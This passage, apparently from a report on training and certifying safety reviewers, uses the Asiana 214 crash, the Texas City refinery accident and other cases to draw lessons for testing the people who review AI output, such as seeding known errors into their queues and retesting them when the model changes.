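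These objections weaken the claim that shortages and poor training caused particular accidents, but they matter less to the claim that a certificate can lose its value. A test whose questions candidates know in advance is weak evidence of competence, and a sailor cannot teach a procedure he does not know, whether or not a collision follows. In its final report on Texas City, the CSB asked the federal workplace safety agency to require companies to evaluate the safety effects of mergers, reorganisations, downsizing and budget cuts. An evaluation written before a cut would reduce hindsight in future investigations by letting investigators compare what managers expected with what happened.

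### When shorter training is better training

A long course can waste time, and an organisation may be able to shorten it without lowering its standard. The FAA credits tower simulators with cutting training time by 27 per cent. At the control centre with 25 per cent departures, a similar cut would shorten training from nine months to about six and a half, and reduce the number in training at once from ten to about seven. This would relieve some of the pressure on the centre even if no more trainees passed.

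The FAA's figure measures time and does not show whether the controllers were as good afterwards. A proper test would assign trainees at random to the long and short courses, give both groups the same unfamiliar emergencies and test them again some months later. Neither the FAA's figure nor the accident cases provide that comparison. Some indirect evidence supports moving time from the classroom to supervised work. *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015) reports a 2012 study in which airline pilots estimated that they had learned about 42 per cent of what they knew about automatic flight systems by flying in normal service. Sixty per cent did not feel fully comfortable with the systems until they had flown in normal service for about three months.

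Tower simulators and BP's computer lessons at Texas City could both be described as efficient training, but trainees in a simulator practise directing traffic, whereas BP's operators mostly answered factual questions. Uber's three-week course was also short, but its trainees practised for the right emergency.

Hours of training are a poor measure of quality. An employer that shortens a course should keep the final assessment at least as demanding, and ideally have someone outside the training department run it. If the pass rate holds up, the cut was probably sensible, but nobody can judge this if the employer shortens the assessment too.

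### An instructor's first flight

The crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214 helps test whether unprepared trainers are always caused by too few staff. On 6 July 2013 the Boeing 777, arriving from Seoul, struck a seawall as it landed at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died. The captain at the controls was still gaining experience on the 777, supervised by an instructor. The instructor was an experienced 777 captain but was on his first flight as an instructor, according to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

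The aeroplane was too high on its approach. To descend faster, the trainee selected an autopilot mode that instead began a climb, because he had already set a higher altitude in case they had to abandon the landing. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which put the autothrottle into a mode where it stopped controlling the speed. Neither captain noticed, nor did the observing first officer. According to the NTSB's *Operational Factors*, the instructor called out "speed" at 90 feet, when the aeroplane was flying at 110 knots. It should have been at 137, and it was now too late to climb away.

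Asiana had trained the instructor in highly structured simulator sessions, but he had never supervised a trainee on a normal flight while an experienced instructor watched him. The NTSB thought that doing so would have made him more aware of how unpredictable such flights can be, and it listed his inadequate supervision among five contributing factors. In its summary, the NTSB mentions fatigue, complicated automation and too little practice in flying by hand, but not a shortage of instructors.

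An airline can prepare trainers badly even when it has enough of them. Asiana had left out of its instructor course a step that the FAA requires for air traffic controllers who train others, and nobody seems to have filled the gap. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014) asked Asiana to have a more experienced instructor observe each new instructor until the new one was proficient. Because this takes up a second senior person's time, a shortage of staff can make the omission harder to repair even if it did not cause it.

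Being assessed during real work also affected the trainee. He told investigators that he was afraid of failing the flight if the approach lights showed him too low. He deferred to the instructor more than a captain normally would, while the instructor took over more of the actions. Each thought the other was responsible for abandoning the landing. On-the-job trainers in other fields also act as both teacher and safety backup, so they and the trainee should agree beforehand on when the trainer will take over.

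More classroom teaching might not have helped. Rosenkrans reports that a ground instructor said he had warned a group including this trainee about the autothrottle exception. Asiana did not change its manuals or ask Boeing about the exception. William Bramble, an NTSB investigator, said practice and training do not easily cure over-reliance on automation. The NTSB also asked for a simpler design and a better low-speed alert.

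The rescue at San Francisco shows why the number of staff and their competence need separate checks. Seven fire vehicles came, though the rules required only three, and the 23 firefighters were enough to fight the fire from outside while some went in and brought out five passengers. But the officer in charge of the attack on the fire had no training in aircraft fires. The NTSB found that his decisions reflected this, although it could not attribute any further injuries to it.

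### What carries over to AI reviewers

Output targets create almost the same pressure across the cases. The software company that told staff to double their merged changes gave its reviewers the same kind of incentive as a metro that needs a desk filled. In both places, the person who approves the work belongs to an organisation that wants it finished. The remedy is also the same. Whoever decides that a reviewer is ready should not be responsible for the backlog.

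A sudden rise in volume can start the shortage loop even if nobody leaves. Suppose the 40-post centre's work doubled in a year, while 15 per cent of its original staff left. It would need 46 newly qualified people. With the same pass rate and nine months' training, it would have 46 trainees at once, more than its 40 qualified staff; with one month's training, it would have about five. The loop is therefore a serious problem for work that takes a long time to learn, such as checking medical advice or security-critical code, and a minor one for spotting obscene pictures.

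When an employer cannot train people fast enough, it can limit the work instead, as Washington's regulator did when it capped the number of overnight work sites on the tracks. A cap on cases per reviewer would at least force managers either to accept slower output or to openly let some output go unreviewed. The cap would have to apply to the number of cases each person actually handles, because an average can hide a day when one person does the work of three.

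The lessons about rare intervention apply less well to programmers and raters. A reactor operator may wait years for a serious fault, whereas a programmer comments on changes every month and a rater judges every answer. Programmers and raters are more like inspectors, who see many sound items and a few bad ones. They can also stop and think, and a company can often reverse a bad approval, while the station master at Larissa had about ten minutes before the trains met. The lessons from reactors and control rooms apply most closely to people who watch an AI agent act in real time and must interrupt it.

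A missed AI error may also do only a little harm to each of many people. Greece eventually produced a 178-page report on Tempi because 57 people died in one night, but 10,000 slightly wrong answers are unlikely to lead to a full investigation. Employers therefore need to measure routinely how often their reviewers catch errors, instead of waiting for a disaster to reveal what went wrong.

Model changes are a harder problem. A reactor licence covers one plant for six years, and the plant changes slowly. An AI provider can replace a model within months, and the new one may make fewer errors but of kinds the reviewer has never seen. Suppose an employer seeds one error each working day. A reviewer would need nearly half of a model's three-month life to reach 29 errors, and could not reach 29 at all if the model were replaced after a month.

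An employer could get a quicker answer by testing a group. Ten reviewers who each see one seeded error a day would reach 29 results within three days. The results could show that the team as a whole was missing the new model's errors, though not which reviewers were weak. The employer could then send more cases to a second reviewer. It is also better to retest when the model changes than on a fixed date, as the Navy should have done when its borrowed sailors changed ships.

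Tests like this can only partly cover errors that have no agreed right answer, such as an unfair shortlist. A reviewer who catches every wrong drug dose an assessor plants may still be poor at judging fairness. The certificate should name the kinds of error it covers. To test the other kinds, an employer could have several experts judge the same cases independently and score reviewers only on the cases where the experts agree, though that leaves out the difficult ones.

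People who review AI output are much easier to train and test than reactor operators. An operator needs a full simulator to practise a serious fault safely, while an employer can put a known error into a reviewer's queue at almost no cost. Software can record what the reviewer saw, how long they took and what they decided. It must also stop any planted error that the reviewer approves, so that the test does no harm. The errors should come from real failures of the current model, because reviewers soon learn to recognise artificial ones.

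Records help only if someone examines them, which seldom happened at Uber or OSE. An employer of AI reviewers will find the data easier to search, but it still needs a competent person to examine what reviewers missed and decide who should stop reviewing. That person will probably be one of its best reviewers, who also has their own queue of reviews to do.
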